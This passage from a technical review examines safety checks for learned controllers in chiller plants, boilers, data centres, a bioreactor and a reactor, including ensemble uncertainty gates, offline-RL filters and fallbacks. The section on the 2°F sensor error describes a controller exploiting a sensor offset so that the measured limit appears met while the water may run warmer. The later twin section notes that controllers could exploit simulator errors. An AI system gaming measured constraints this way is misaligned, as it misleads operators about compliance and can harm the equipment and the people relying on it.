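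Luo and colleagues do not show that the deviation is calibrated, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. BCOOLER's networks have no variance output, so the deviation leaves out random variation from events such as a burst of sunshine or a busy lunch hour in the restaurants. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.8°F. Combining it with the 0.3°F of disagreement gives a total standard deviation of 0.85°F, which raises the first candidate's chance of exceeding the limit from 0.4% to about 17%.

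The team could have checked calibration with little effort. Fifteen minutes after each decision, the sensors have recorded the actual peak, and if the deviation is calibrated, about 84% of peaks should be below μ + σ. BCOOLER probably made around 13,000 decisions at each site, which is plenty for a first estimate. But the check would cover only the actions that the controller carried out, and calibration might differ for the candidates it rejected.

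### Handing control back to the rules

By default, the rules ran the plant, and BCOOLER's setpoints took effect only after an operator flipped a switch in the building management system. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if no candidate survived. The developers and Trane could also disable BCOOLER by hand whenever a recommendation worried them. Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

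The rules take over when no candidate survives, a case that Gamble and Gao left open in their account of the 2018 system. This handover also means that a test of single actions can serve as a test of the plant's state. In weather unlike any in the records, σ might be so large for every candidate that none passes, and the rules would take over. It is unclear whether this ever happened. The empty lists that Luo and colleagues describe came from contradictory constraints, which the team and Trane then found and fixed.

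The team also found some false vetoes by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it, and the team relaxed those constraints. This comparison can't reveal false vetoes of actions that the rule-based controller never takes.

A takeover after a violation comes late, and a 15-minute forecast is too short for some decisions. To protect the machines, chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the controller had to predict whether the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. The team replaced the networks with fixed rules for this decision, based on engineering knowledge and past data. They did this to make learning easier, but it also helps keep the plant recoverable,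 because a wrong forecast can no longer cause the shutdown of a chiller that the building will soon need.

### The live tests

Each test lasted about three months. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch because the previous controller's effects might linger. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. This design gives much stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison for the 2018 system.

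BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, assuming the results are in the same order as the site descriptions. The rules were a fair baseline because the project had tuned them beforehand. One source of savings was colder water from the cooling towers, which takes more power in the towers but saves more in the chillers. BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low loads, perhaps because equipment near full capacity leaves few choices.

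Both results are plausible given the results of other trials. Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the field tests in their review used methods that might give unreliable results. In the remaining tests, the average cost saving in commercial buildings was 13%.

BCOOLER's savings cover only the chiller plant, though, not the fans that blow air over the cold-water coils. Warmer chilled water saves energy at the chillers but can make those fans use more. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, analyse a similar problem, in which researchers control a few rooms and ignore the heat that flows in from the others. In their simulated example, a heating controller appeared to save $1.83 over five days, but heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was $0.62. Luo and colleagues do not report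 fan energy, so the size of any such effect at their sites is unknown.

BCOOLER satisfied the predicted constraints most of the time, about as often as the rules did. Some of the limits were too tight at first, and both controllers broke them. By this measure, the whole system was roughly as safe as the rules, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. The team ran no ablations, tests that remove one component to measure its effect. They explain that the plants kept changing, so a reliable comparison would have required running each version for a long time.

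That is a good reason not to test every component's effect on savings. But the team could still have logged how often the uncertainty margin changed the chosen action, because the software already had μ and σ for every candidate. Google could have done the same in 2018.

### Networks that ignored the actions

The rules always respond to the same conditions in the same way, and many of their setpoints never changed in the records. A network can fit such records well using only the weather and the load, and BCOOLER's early models did this. Their errors on past data were small, but their forecasts often didn't change when the team varied the action inputs. A controller that chooses among 100,000 actions needs forecasts that distinguish them. Lazic and colleagues had found a similar problem with the ordinary records from Google's server floor.

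In an invented example, the chiller setpoint was 44°F throughout the records. All ten networks learn to forecast supply water at about 44°F regardless of the setpoint. For a setpoint of 50°F, they forecast 44.3 ± 0.2°F. The filter accepts the action, and the building receives water at 50°F.

This possible failure of the gate can only be inferred, because Luo and colleagues report that the forecasts were insensitive to the actions, but not how much the networks disagreed. At an unfamiliar setpoint, the ten networks' forecasts might have shifted in different directions and cancelled out in the average. The deviation would then have been large, and the filter would have rejected the action.

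The team diagnosed the problem with sensitivity tests modelled on software unit tests. They took one moment from the records, changed a single action, kept everything else fixed, and compared the change in the forecast with the change that should occur. In one test, they moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree either side of 42°F and checked the forecast energy use. In another, they changed the number of chillers. In mild weather, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons but less at 800 tons, and a useful model has to predict both correctly.

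The team collected a few dozen such relationships from cooling engineers and past data, then combined the tests into a single score:

average of |forecast change − expected change| / normalising factor.

The score is averaged over data points and then over relationships, and the normalising factor stops the relationships with the largest values from dominating. A lower score is better. This score, rather than ordinary prediction error, became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

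Two changes made the forecasts more responsive. The team first reduced the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and gave each group of outputs only its relevant inputs, even though this sometimes increased the prediction error. The networks still missed some relationships, including the effect of the number of condenser-water pumps on energy use, so the team then trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the rules had produced about ten times as much data.

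These tests examine the average forecast, not the deviation. An engineer could use the same method to test the gate directly, by moving a setpoint to a value absent from the records and checking that the deviation grew. If it didn't, the gate would not protect against unfamiliar actions, however accurate the forecasts were for familiar ones. Luo and colleagues do not report such a test.

### A 2°F sensor error

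BCOOLER also learned to exploit a sensor error. The 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, but each chiller regulated its water using its own sensor. The chiller's sensor sometimes read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that the pipe sensor measured at 43°F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still have the pipe sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements it discovered.

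The improvement lasts only while the sensor error persists. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47°F will produce water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit. The networks all learned from records that contain the offset, so they will all still predict 45°F and the gate will accept the action. This danger is realistic, because the team's plots of the two sensors show a sudden jump when somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors. The team does not report that the recalibration caused a violation.

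Daily retraining would correct the forecasts only gradually. If the networks are trained on 45 days of BCOOLER's data, one new day adds about 2% to the training set. The gate might react sooner if the inputs include the current temperatures from both sensors, because readings that suddenly agree would be unlike the training data. By then the warm water would already be in the pipe, and the building would depend on the automatic takeover.

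It also matters which sensor is wrong. If the chiller's sensor reads too high, the water is at 45°F and BCOOLER has only removed an unnecessary margin. If the pipe's sensor reads too low, the building has been receiving water at 47°F while every record shows that the limit was met. The gate can't distinguish these cases, because it compares forecasts only with one another and with a limit on the same sensor's reading.

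Other changes can also make the records out of date. Mineral scale and dirt reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restores it immediately. During the live tests, engineers made several changes to the software that turns BCOOLER's setpoints into commands. A later section covers methods for correcting thresholds after such changes. The gate may also fail to detect a missing reading. When a sensor sent no reading in the current five-minute period, the software could substitute a recent value, which probably wouldn't make the networks disagree more than usual.

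### Why ten networks can make the same mistake

The filter uses the spread of the forecasts as a measure of their error. How well this works depends on whether the networks make their errors independently. Suppose that each of M networks has errors with standard deviation e, and that the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. Then

error of the average forecast = e √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

typical disagreement = e √[(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M)].

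For ten networks with e = 1°F, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average forecast | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32°F | 0.95°F |
| 0.44 | 0.70°F | 0.71°F |
| 0.9 | 0.95°F | 0.30°F |
| 0.99 | 1.00°F | 0.09°F |

When the errors are independent, the disagreement overstates the error of the average, and the gate blocks more actions than necessary. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement understates the error by a factor of three. The candidate with a forecast of 44.2 ± 0.3°F would then have a 20% chance of exceeding the limit, even with no random variation in the plant. Adding networks barely helps. With 100 networks and the same correlation, the error is still 0.95°F and the disagreement is 0.31°F.

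Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite an older result from Breiman, who developed the random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. He showed that a limit on the forest's error depends on how accurate the trees are and how strongly they are correlated. An ensemble therefore needs members that are individually accurate and make different errors. BCOOLER's networks share their design, inputs, records and training objective, so little makes their errors differ. DeepMind's patent allowed for more variety, but variety doesn't always help, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found with random resampling.

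Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, work out more exactly what the disagreement depends on. They analyse ensembles whose members differ only in their random starting weights, in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks, for which the result of training has an exact formula. Their analysis concerns reinforcement learning, but it simplifies when the networks forecast measured outcomes directly, as BCOOLER's do. The disagreement at an input x becomes

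s(x) = √ E[(f₀(x) − C f₀(X))²],

where f₀ is a network before training, X is the set of training inputs, C is a set of weights that reflects how similar x is to each training input, and E is the average over random starts. The outcomes in the training data do not appear in the formula, so a sensor that read 2°F too high throughout the records would shift the forecasts and leave the disagreement exactly the same.

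In this idealised case, ensemble disagreement is just a novelty score. An unfamiliar setpoint would still increase the disagreement, which is mildly reassuring about the early models that ignored the actions. But BCOOLER's layers had only 128 units, and networks of ordinary size may learn to ignore an input.

Ghasemipour and colleagues focused mainly on another way ensemble members can lose their independence. Many reinforcement-learning methods train the networks towards a target that includes the networks' own forecasts. If all the members share one deliberately pessimistic target, the final estimate can be too optimistic. This happened in 221 of 1,000 randomly generated problems in a simulation. They recommend giving each network its own target. They also recommend training completely separate networks, because ensembles that share parts to save computation did worse on difficult tasks.

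BCOOLER avoided this flaw because it had separate networks and used sensor measurements as targets. One of the team's other reasons for choosing measured targets was that facility managers find a fixed forecast period easier to understand.

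## Coal-fired power stations and data centres in China: screening for uncertainty during training

A developer can also deal with uncertainty before deployment, by training the controller not to rely on actions that the records don't support. Two projects led by Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University did this, one at coal-fired power stations and the other in a commercial data centre.

### Learning from the log alone

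In offline reinforcement learning, a controller learns from stored records and never tries an action on the plant during training. This suits a boiler, whose operators have years of records and can't let a half-trained controller experiment.

The controller learns a value Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

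r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state and π(s′) is the action the controller would choose there. The log supplies r and s′, but π(s′) may be an action that no operator ever took in that state. Its value is then an extrapolation with no measurement behind it.

Because the controller chooses actions with high estimated values, it tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose that at a certain load the operators always kept an air valve between 40% and 60% open, and the learned value there is about 50. For 90% open, the network extrapolates a value of 53, but the true value is 45. A controller that could experiment would open the valve to 90%, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline controller never gets that correction. With γ = 0.99, the error of 8 also raises the target for the preceding state by 7.9, and the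 error continues to pass back to earlier states in the log. If every update added an overestimate of 0.1, the total would approach 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

The usual remedy is to keep the controller close to the recorded actions, but if it stays too close, it can do little more than imitate the operators. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) wanted their controller to go beyond the recorded data wherever a simulator seemed reliable.

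### DeepThermal's boilers

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, blows the powder and air into a furnace at 20 to 48 points, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Modern units already have a combustion efficiency of 90% to 94%, but they burn so much coal that, by the team's estimate, raising efficiency by half a percentage point at a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons a year.

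The team trained on one to two years of records from each station. They left out very old records because the equipment had changed since. They condensed more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables into 100 to 170 inputs and 30 to 50 actions, with a reading every 20 to 30 seconds. The reward weighted efficiency at 80% and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 20%.

Training added violations of the safety limits on load, pressure and temperature into a weighted total, and kept the expected total below a set threshold. This is weaker than a hard constraint, because the controller can occasionally exceed a pressure limit if its other violations add little to the total.

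One to two years of data may not contain the best way to run a boiler, so the team also trained a neural network to simulate combustion. Their algorithm, MORE (Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Restrictive Exploration), runs the controller in the simulator from recorded states and screens the results before the controller learns from them.

### Two filters and a penalty

The first filter tests how sensitive the simulator is to small changes in its input. MORE adds K small random perturbations to the state and action, runs the simulator on each, and calculates the variance u of the changes in the output. It discards the sample unless u is below a threshold. For small perturbations with standard deviation σ and a single output f,

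u ≈ σ² ‖∇f‖²,

so the filter measures how steep the simulator is at that point. Steepness is a reasonable warning sign, since a forecast that swings with tiny changes in the input is hard to trust, but it is not the same as error. A real furnace may respond sharply to an air valve, and the filter would then discard accurate samples. A simulator that ignored the valve would have no slope in that direction and would pass easily. BCOOLER's early networks had exactly this fault, so the danger is realistic for models trained on routine operation.

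The second filter estimates how common the state and action are in the log. It uses a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that also gives a lower bound on the log-probability of its input. MORE uses this bound as a density score p. Samples above a threshold l keep their full reward r, and the rest get

r / (1 + κ(l − p)).

Suppose the simulator predicts a reward of 0.80 for an unusual valve setting with p = −2.6, and the threshold is −2.0. With κ = 5, the value the team used in its benchmark tests, the divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4 and the reward falls to 0.20. A less unusual setting with the same predicted reward and p = −2.1 would have a divisor of 1.5 and a reward of 0.53. A well-documented setting with a predicted reward of 0.75 now scores higher than both. The method requires positive rewards, which the team's definition ensures, because dividing a negative reward would raise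 it.

The penalty applies to each step separately. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 0.80 per step gives a discounted total of 80. A single penalised step lowers this to 79.4, while staying in the rare region forever lowers it to 20. MORE therefore discourages staying in unfamiliar conditions much more than passing through them. That is sensible for energy use, but a furnace can exceed a pressure limit in one step.

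MORE also leaves the predicted safety costs of rare samples unchanged. If the simulator underestimates furnace pressure in a rare region, the penalty lowers the reward there, but the low estimate still counts towards the safety budget. Only the sensitivity filter removes the whole sample, including its cost, and it does so only where small changes in input cause large changes in the simulator's predictions. DeepMind's cooling patent had a similar gap, since it penalised disagreement about energy but not about temperature.

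MORE screens simulated data less severely than two earlier methods. MOPO reduces the reward of every simulated step according to the model's uncertainty, and MOReL ends a simulated run as soon as the models in an ensemble disagree too much. MORE penalises only low-density samples, so the controller can learn from the simulator's predictions when they seem dependable.

### Threshold tests on a simulated runner

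The team set both thresholds as percentiles of the recorded data's scores. They tested different values on halfcheetah, a benchmark simulation of a two-legged runner, using a varied set of records from many stages of another controller's training and a narrow set from a single partly trained controller.

| Threshold | Varied records | Narrow records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (40th or 70th percentile) | 70th did better | 40th did better |
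| Density (10th, 40th or 70th percentile) | 10th did best | 40th did best |

Lenient thresholds worked better with varied records, from which the simulator could learn to generalise, while strict thresholds worked better with narrow records. Boiler logs are probably closer to the narrow records, because Zhan and colleagues describe the operators' strategies as stereotyped. That would favour strict thresholds at the stations, but the team did not publish the thresholds used there or any test of the filters on a boiler.

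Even the lenient settings are strict for a runtime gate. A sensitivity threshold at the 70th percentile would reject 30% of the recorded data, and a density threshold at the 10th percentile would penalise 10% of it. During training, this affects only some simulated samples, which are easy to replace. At runtime, a gate that rejected 30% of ordinary actions would hand the plant to the fallback controller for much of the day.

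The comparison with MOPO comes closest to testing selective screening. MORE outscored MOPO on all three narrow datasets (5,970 to 4,972, 1,264 to 892, and 3,649 to 817), but MOPO did better on two of the three varied ones. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the filters may not explain the whole gap. MORE had the highest score of all the methods compared on two of the six datasets.

### An hour at a time, with an operator at the controls

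The team deployed DeepThermal at four stations and published test results from two. In three tests at the Nanning station, each lasting between 1 and 1.5 hours, efficiency gains peaked at 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points within about an hour. In three further tests at the Langfang station in July 2020, one of which lasted about two hours, the gains peaked at 0.56, 0.65 and 0.51 points.

Each figure is the largest rise above the starting value, which overstates the controller's effect because efficiency fluctuates and would usually exceed its starting value at some point in an hour of unchanged operation. The tests included no comparison periods under the operators' normal control. Other measurements do support a real improvement. In the 0.65-point test, for example, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 °C to 128.1 °C, so less heat was escaping up the chimney. *DeepThermal* does not show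 whether the gains lasted for weeks. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists the system among real-world deployments and repeats the Nanning figures, but adds no new measurements.

Human operators applied the recommendations. Their screen showed the current and recommended value of each control, with large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. An experienced operator could block a strange recommendation by refusing to apply it. But the colours showed only the size of the difference, and the published description of the screen includes no measure of how well the data supported the recommendation. A red value could therefore mark a valuable correction or an extrapolation. The team did not report how often operators refused recommendations, so it is unclear from the tests how much of the safety came from screening and how much from the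 operators.

### A data centre with direct control

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a controller that acted without an operator. It set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a Chinese data centre that hosted a large video-sharing website. The controller learned from 20 months of records in one room and 15 in the other. These records covered a narrow range of conditions because conventional controllers had produced them. Data from the team's own small test facility, where they could vary the server load and the controls, covered a broader range.

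Training chose the controller π that maximised the average over the log of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − L(s, π(s)).

The first term rewards actions with a high learned value. The second penalises the distance between the controller's action and the recorded action a. Moving a fan 10 percentage points from its recorded speed adds 0.01 to the penalty, and moving it 30 points adds nine times as much. The constant λ sets how much learned value is needed to outweigh the penalty.

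The third term, L, comes from time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. One network, f, predicts how the room's state will change, and another, g, predicts the change in reverse. With z as the networks' internal description of the state,

L = ‖f(z, a) + g(z + f(z, a), a)‖².

If f predicts a change of +0.5 and g, starting from the new state, predicts −0.5, the penalty is zero. If g predicts −0.3, the penalty is 0.04. The test checks whether the two predicted changes cancel out. Despite its name, it doesn't require heat to flow from cold air to hot. Like ensemble disagreement, it can miss an error that both networks learned from the same log.

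The team tested the controller with and without this term at their test facility with 22 servers and one cooling unit. With the term, the controller saved more energy and its model was more accurate. This is evidence that the term helps the controller generalise, but the published comparison doesn't measure its effect on safety.

In another test at the same facility, CQL, a well-known offline method that lowers the learned values of unfamiliar actions, let the air in front of the servers exceed a 22 °C limit. Zhan and colleagues' controller kept the air below it. This suggests that caution about unfamiliar actions during training is not enough by itself to keep the air within a temperature limit.

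### From four cooling units to all of them

The data centre's operator at first let the team control only four of the ten or eleven units in each room. After good results, the team moved to six and then to all of them. Between January and December 2024, the controller ran for more than 2,000 hours, and the team reported no violations of the safety or operating limits.

| Units under learned control | Saving in Room A | Saving in Room B |
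|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All | 21% | 20% |

The savings are reductions in the cooling units' energy use relative to the energy used by the servers. They exclude the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. In Room A the units drew only about 24 kW for 550 kW of servers, so the largest saving was around 5 kW. The controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which could have moved some of the energy use to the water plant. The team found little change in the pump speed or the water temperature when the controller took over, but did not report the chillers' energy use.

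The 21% figure compares one full day under the learned controller in November with seven and a half daytime hours under the conventional controllers in May, so differences in season and time of day may account for part of it. Two consecutive 14-day runs in June and July provide better evidence. The same four units ran under learned control in the first run and conventional control in the second. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load, and both kept the air in front of the servers below 25 °C.

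Expanding in stages was itself a safety measure. While the learned controller ran only four units, the conventional controllers on the others could compensate for a mistake. That protection ended when the learned controller took over every unit, and the all-unit runs in the main comparison lasted only 24 hours in one room and 55 hours in the other. Even the full record is short for judging how often rare violations happen. If they happened at random and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 13 a year.

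*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling based on the Frontier supercomputer, proposes adding a "shadow mode" stage before a controller operates any equipment. The controller would receive live readings and log its decisions, and engineers would compare those decisions with the existing system's. The Tsinghua team similarly inspected the controller's outputs before connecting it to the units.

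### Runtime checks in the data centre

According to the deployment appendix, the software removes faulty sensor readings at run time, averages the controller's latest action with the previous four, and writes the result directly to the cooling units. Zhan and colleagues describe no uncertainty score for live actions and no automatic switch back to the conventional controllers. The training reward included a penalty that grew as the air temperature approached and passed its limit. The site may have had its own alarms, and staff could presumably restore conventional control, but the account doesn't cover either.

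Averaging does weaken a sudden bad action. If the controller has held a fan at 60% and its output suddenly drops to 30% and stays there, the next five commands will be 54%, 48%, 42%, 36% and 30%. At one command every five minutes, the fan takes 20 minutes from the first reduction to reach 30%, which gives staff some time to notice. However, averaging also delays good actions. If the server load jumps and the controller's output rises from 60% to 90%, the first command is only 66%.

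### When conditions change after training

Unlike a gate at the actuator, screening during training teaches the controller good alternatives to unsupported actions, so nothing needs to interrupt it later, and it causes no false vetoes at run time. But all of the screening compares actions with the log as it stood at training time. The data-centre objective, for example, averages only over recorded states. In a state unlike any in the log, the controller extrapolates and its action goes to the equipment.

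Suppose a power station starts to burn a wetter coal than any in its records. DeepThermal's operators can enter the coal's chemical properties by hand. If they do, the controller still returns recommendations in the usual format, and the two filters have no effect because they screened only training samples. A gate that scored the live state, as BCOOLER's filter scored each candidate from current readings, could flag the unfamiliar coal. If the operators forget to update the values, the gate may miss it too, because the inputs still describe a familiar coal.

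Both Tsinghua systems can learn from new records every few months. This suits slow changes such as wear, but a new type of coal or a failed fan may need a response within minutes.

DeepThermal already has most of what a gate would need. The autoencoder could score the live state and the recommended action before the recommendation appeared on the screen. Its threshold would have to be much more lenient than those in the benchmark tests, and the team would need to check that low scores coincided with large errors on the boiler.

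Other researchers add protection after training. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) adds a correction layer that adjusts a trained controller's actions in real time, without retraining the controller. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) treats deployment as a single decision to deploy the controller, abstain or reject it, with conventional control as the fallback. It gives a statistical bound on the risk of wrongly approving a controller, but the bound covers only a specified range of operating stresses and no longer applies if the plant later leaves that range.

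### Testing actions in a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant that updates itself from the plant's sensors. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, propose testing every action in such a twin before a data centre carries it out. Several learned controllers, trained in the twin with different algorithms, each suggest an action. The twin simulates the results. If an action would break a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest safe one,

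a_safe = the safe action a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖,

and then picks the best of the candidates. An expert can approve the choice, change it or fall back on a more conservative strategy.

Unlike DeepThermal's filters, this check would use current conditions. It also relies partly on physics, which may be more reliable than a purely learned model where records are sparse. But it checks limits and doesn't score uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues leave algorithms that account for the twin's uncertainty to future work.

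The published results come entirely from the twin, which the team built with the building simulator EnergyPlus and calibrated against a real data centre. Controlling the air-handling units alone saved 3.08% of energy compared with conventional rules, and also adjusting the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09%. Both strategies kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C and its humidity between 30% and 60% throughout. The case study used the twin to choose between finished controllers, so it did not test the action-by-action check on a running plant.

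The twin's average error for the total power of the cooling plant was 1.86%, around half the savings. Some of that error should cancel when comparing two strategies in the twin, though perhaps less for the strategy that saved 4.09%, which used colder water than the conventional rules. The published accuracy figures also leave out the temperature and humidity of the air entering the servers, the two quantities with limits. The controllers were trained and evaluated in the same twin, so they could have learned to exploit its errors. If the twin underestimates the temperature of a hot spot, a controller can save energy by letting that spot get hotter, and the twin will still show full compliance.

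## Chemical and nuclear process control: checking predictions against the process

A controller can allow for its model's errors before it acts, as in a simulated bioreactor, or it can act and then check whether the plant responds as the model predicted, as in a simulated nuclear reactor. Like the Tsinghua systems, the bioreactor controller learns its caution during training, but its developers tried to tie that caution to a chosen probability of breaking a limit.

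### Forecasting a batch of algae

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) trains a controller for a tank in which microalgae make lutein, a yellow pigment. Once a day for six days, the controller sets the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate, which feeds the algae. Three constraints apply throughout: a maximum concentration of algae, a minimum concentration of nitrate and a maximum ratio of lutein to algae.

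The team simulated the tank with differential equations whose growth parameters varied randomly. They ran 32 batches with varied settings and fitted a model to the results without using the equations. The batches provided only about 190 day-long steps to learn from, compared with the 10,000 examples a month that BCOOLER's networks received. Because there was so little data, the team chose a Gaussian process.

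A Gaussian process forecasts an outcome from the outcomes of similar past cases, and its uncertainty depends on how many similar cases there are. An engineer first chooses a function k(v, v′) that measures the similarity of two inputs, where each input v combines a state and an action. The forecast and its variance for a new input v* are

μ(v*) = k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(v*) = k(v*, v*) − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k*.

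Here y lists the past outcomes, k* holds the similarity of the new input to each past input, K holds the similarities among the past inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σₙ² is the noise variance. The forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes. Its variance starts at k(v*, v*), the uncertainty with no data, and falls as more past inputs resemble the new one. Adding σₙ² gives the variance for a single day's outcome, which includes noise.

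Suppose the model has only one past record, the noise variance is 0.01, and similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2). The standard deviation is then 0.10 for a repeat of the recorded input, 0.80 for an input one unit away, and 1.00 for an input three units away, which is no better than with no record.

The formula for the variance doesn't include the past outcomes y, as with the idealised ensembles that Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed, so the variance can't reveal a constant sensor error. The outcomes affect the variance only indirectly, when the engineer fits the similarity function and the noise level to the data.

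### Turning variance into a margin

Mowbray and colleagues kept the forecast away from each limit by a margin proportional to its standard deviation, as BCOOLER's filter did. For a quantity with forecast m, standard deviation s and upper limit b, the tightened constraint is

m + ξ √((1 − p)/p) s ≤ b,

where p is the permitted probability of a violation and ξ is a tuning factor between 0 and 1. The square root comes from Cantelli's inequality. Whatever the shape of a distribution, the chance of exceeding its mean by δ or more is at most

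s² / (s² + δ²).

Setting this equal to p and solving for δ gives δ = s√((1 − p)/p).

The team allowed a violation in 0.1% of batches and divided this equally among the three constraints, so p = 0.00033 for each. This gives a margin of 55 standard deviations before tuning, compared with one in BCOOLER. If the algae forecast had a standard deviation of 0.05 grams per litre, the margin would be 2.7 grams per litre. The limit is 2.6, so no algae would be allowed in the tank. If the errors followed a normal distribution, 3.4 standard deviations would be enough, and the margin would be 0.17. The team needed the factor ξ because covering every possible distribution makes the margin 16 times as large as a normal distribution requires.

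To tune it, they chose a trial value of ξ for each constraint, trained a complete controller with the resulting margins, and simulated batches with the Gaussian-process model. They then used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a second Gaussian process to the results so far and picks the next trial values by their expected improvement. The score to maximise was

(J − 0.1 σ_J) × exp[−(F − 0.999)²],

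where J is the average reward from the process, σ_J is its standard deviation, and F is a statistical lower bound on the share of batches with no violation.

This score enforces the target only weakly. With F = 0.9, the exponential factor is 0.99, so a controller that might break a limit in one batch in ten loses only 1% of its score. It could beat a compliant controller by earning slightly more reward. Mowbray and colleagues note that a larger constant in the exponent would strengthen the incentive but could make the search harder. Discarding every trial with F below 0.999 would enforce the target directly.

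The training reward provides a stronger incentive by penalizing the controller for breaking a tightened constraint and for entering states where the model's variance is high. These penalties are still soft, so the controller can in principle incur one in return for more lutein.

### Five hundred batches without a violation

The finished controller broke no constraints in 500 batches simulated with the original equations. The team compared it with two conventional methods: a plan optimised before the batch starts, from four starting conditions, and nonlinear model-predictive control, which replans each day from the measured state.

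| Method | Batches with no violation | Average process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller with tuned margins | 100% | 15.23 |
| Plan optimised in advance | 5–7% | 16.61–16.68 |
| Nonlinear model-predictive control | 15% | 11.58 |

The learned controller's process reward was about 8% lower than that of the optimised plans. The reward rises with lutein and falls with leftover nitrate and changes in the settings, so the loss of lutein alone could be different. Mowbray and colleagues do not report that loss.

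The conventional methods had the advantage of an exact model of the average process, but they were seriously handicapped by ignoring its random variation. An optimiser that ignores variation tends to plan right up to a limit, and even a small disturbance then pushes the process past it. The predictive controller often found no plan that satisfied the constraints. A margin for random variation might have prevented most of these failures, and Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their controller with the best existing methods, which include such a margin. The results are therefore clearer evidence for margins than for reinforcement learning.

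Five hundred batches without a violation show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below 0.6%, so they don't confirm the target of 0.1%. Confirming it would take about 3,000 such batches, which is feasible in a simulation but would take almost 50 years in a single real tank.

Once trained, the controller is a neural network that sets the light and nitrate without using the Gaussian process. Mowbray and colleagues warn that it will probably perform worse if a batch starts in a condition that the training did not cover. The Gaussian process could also serve as a runtime gate that forecasts the result of each day's proposed settings and switches to a standard recipe if the forecast violates a tightened constraint. Decisions are a day apart, so there would be ample time for the calculation.

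A check after the action would be much less useful in this tank. If the controller sets the light too high on Monday, the mismatch first appears in Tuesday's measurements, after the algae have grown. The operator can add nitrate the next day but can't easily take algae out. In a reactor, the effects of an action appear within seconds, and the operator can shut the plant down.

### A failing pump in a nuclear reactor

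Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) describe NAMAC, an advisory system for reactor operators, in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*. They tested it on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, an American reactor cooled by liquid sodium. In the main test, one of the two primary pumps slows to half speed over 50 seconds. Less sodium flows through the core, so the fuel gets hotter. The hottest fuel has to stay below 685 °C.

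No sensor measures that temperature directly. NAMAC estimates it with a small neural network from sodium temperatures at three places in the reactor. It then lists possible responses, each of which specifies a new speed for the healthy pump and the fuel temperature at which to start changing it. A second network forecasts the highest fuel temperature over the next 200 seconds for each response, and NAMAC recommends the response with the largest margin,

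margin = 685 °C − forecast highest temperature.

If no response has a positive margin, NAMAC recommends an emergency shutdown, which nuclear engineers call a scram.

Ten seconds after the pump began to fail, NAMAC recommended running the other pump at 150% of its normal speed immediately.

| Case | Highest fuel temperature | Margin to 685 °C |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 698.8 °C | −13.8 °C |
| Recommended action, forecast | 664.1 °C | 20.9 °C |
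| Recommended action, simulated result | 655.5 °C | 29.5 °C |

The recommendation worked, and the forecast erred on the safe side by 8.6 °C. But the test conditions were favorable: the sensors had no errors, NAMAC was notified of the accident as soon as it began, and the simulation paused while NAMAC calculated. The team used the same simulator to train and test the networks, so the test didn't measure the effect of differences between the simulator and a real reactor. They also left pump reliability out of the assessment, although the recommendation depended on running one pump at its maximum speed.

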